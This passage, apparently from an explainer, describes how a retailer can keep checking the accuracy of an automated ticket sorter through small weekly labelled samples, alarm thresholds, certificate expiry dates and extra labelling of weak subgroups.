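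The third is a small, regular supply of new labels. Suppose a reviewer labels 20 random tickets a week, and the retailer investigates if at least nine of the 80 answers from any four weeks are wrong. If the sorter is still 95% accurate, each four-week block has a 1.8% chance of a false alarm. If accuracy has fallen to 85%, the chance of an alarm is 87%. If it has fallen to 90%, the chance is only 41%, so smaller losses take several months to find. The tickets must come from all traffic, including those that no customer complained about.

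The fourth is an expiry date. Any known change to the system should end the certificate at once, and otherwise it should lapse after a fixed period, such as three months. No formula gives that period, but old logs can help the retailer choose it. The retailer can apply the sorter's accuracy on each kind of ticket to last year's monthly mix and see how soon overall accuracy would have fallen below the requirement. A shop with a large Christmas peak may need a new certificate before the peak begins.

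### What monitoring without labels misses

The first two checks can miss a serious loss of accuracy if nobody labels any answers. The simplest case is a change in what counts as acceptable. If the retailer moves refunds from the billing team to the returns team, the sorter may keep sending them to billing. Those answers are now wrong, but the tickets, replies and agreement rate look the same as before.

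Unanimous mistakes on a new kind of ticket are also hard to see, because they may raise the agreement rate. An update can raise it too, by replacing scattered mistakes with consistent ones. The repeat questions would probably reveal that the system had changed, but the higher agreement could look like an improvement.

Even labeling a random sample of tickets can miss a problem in a small group. If accuracy on a tenth of the tickets falls from 95% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only 4.5 points, and the four-week rule has about a one-in-three chance of raising an alarm. The retailer should therefore label extra tickets from groups where accuracy is already low or mistakes do the most harm, and track their results separately.
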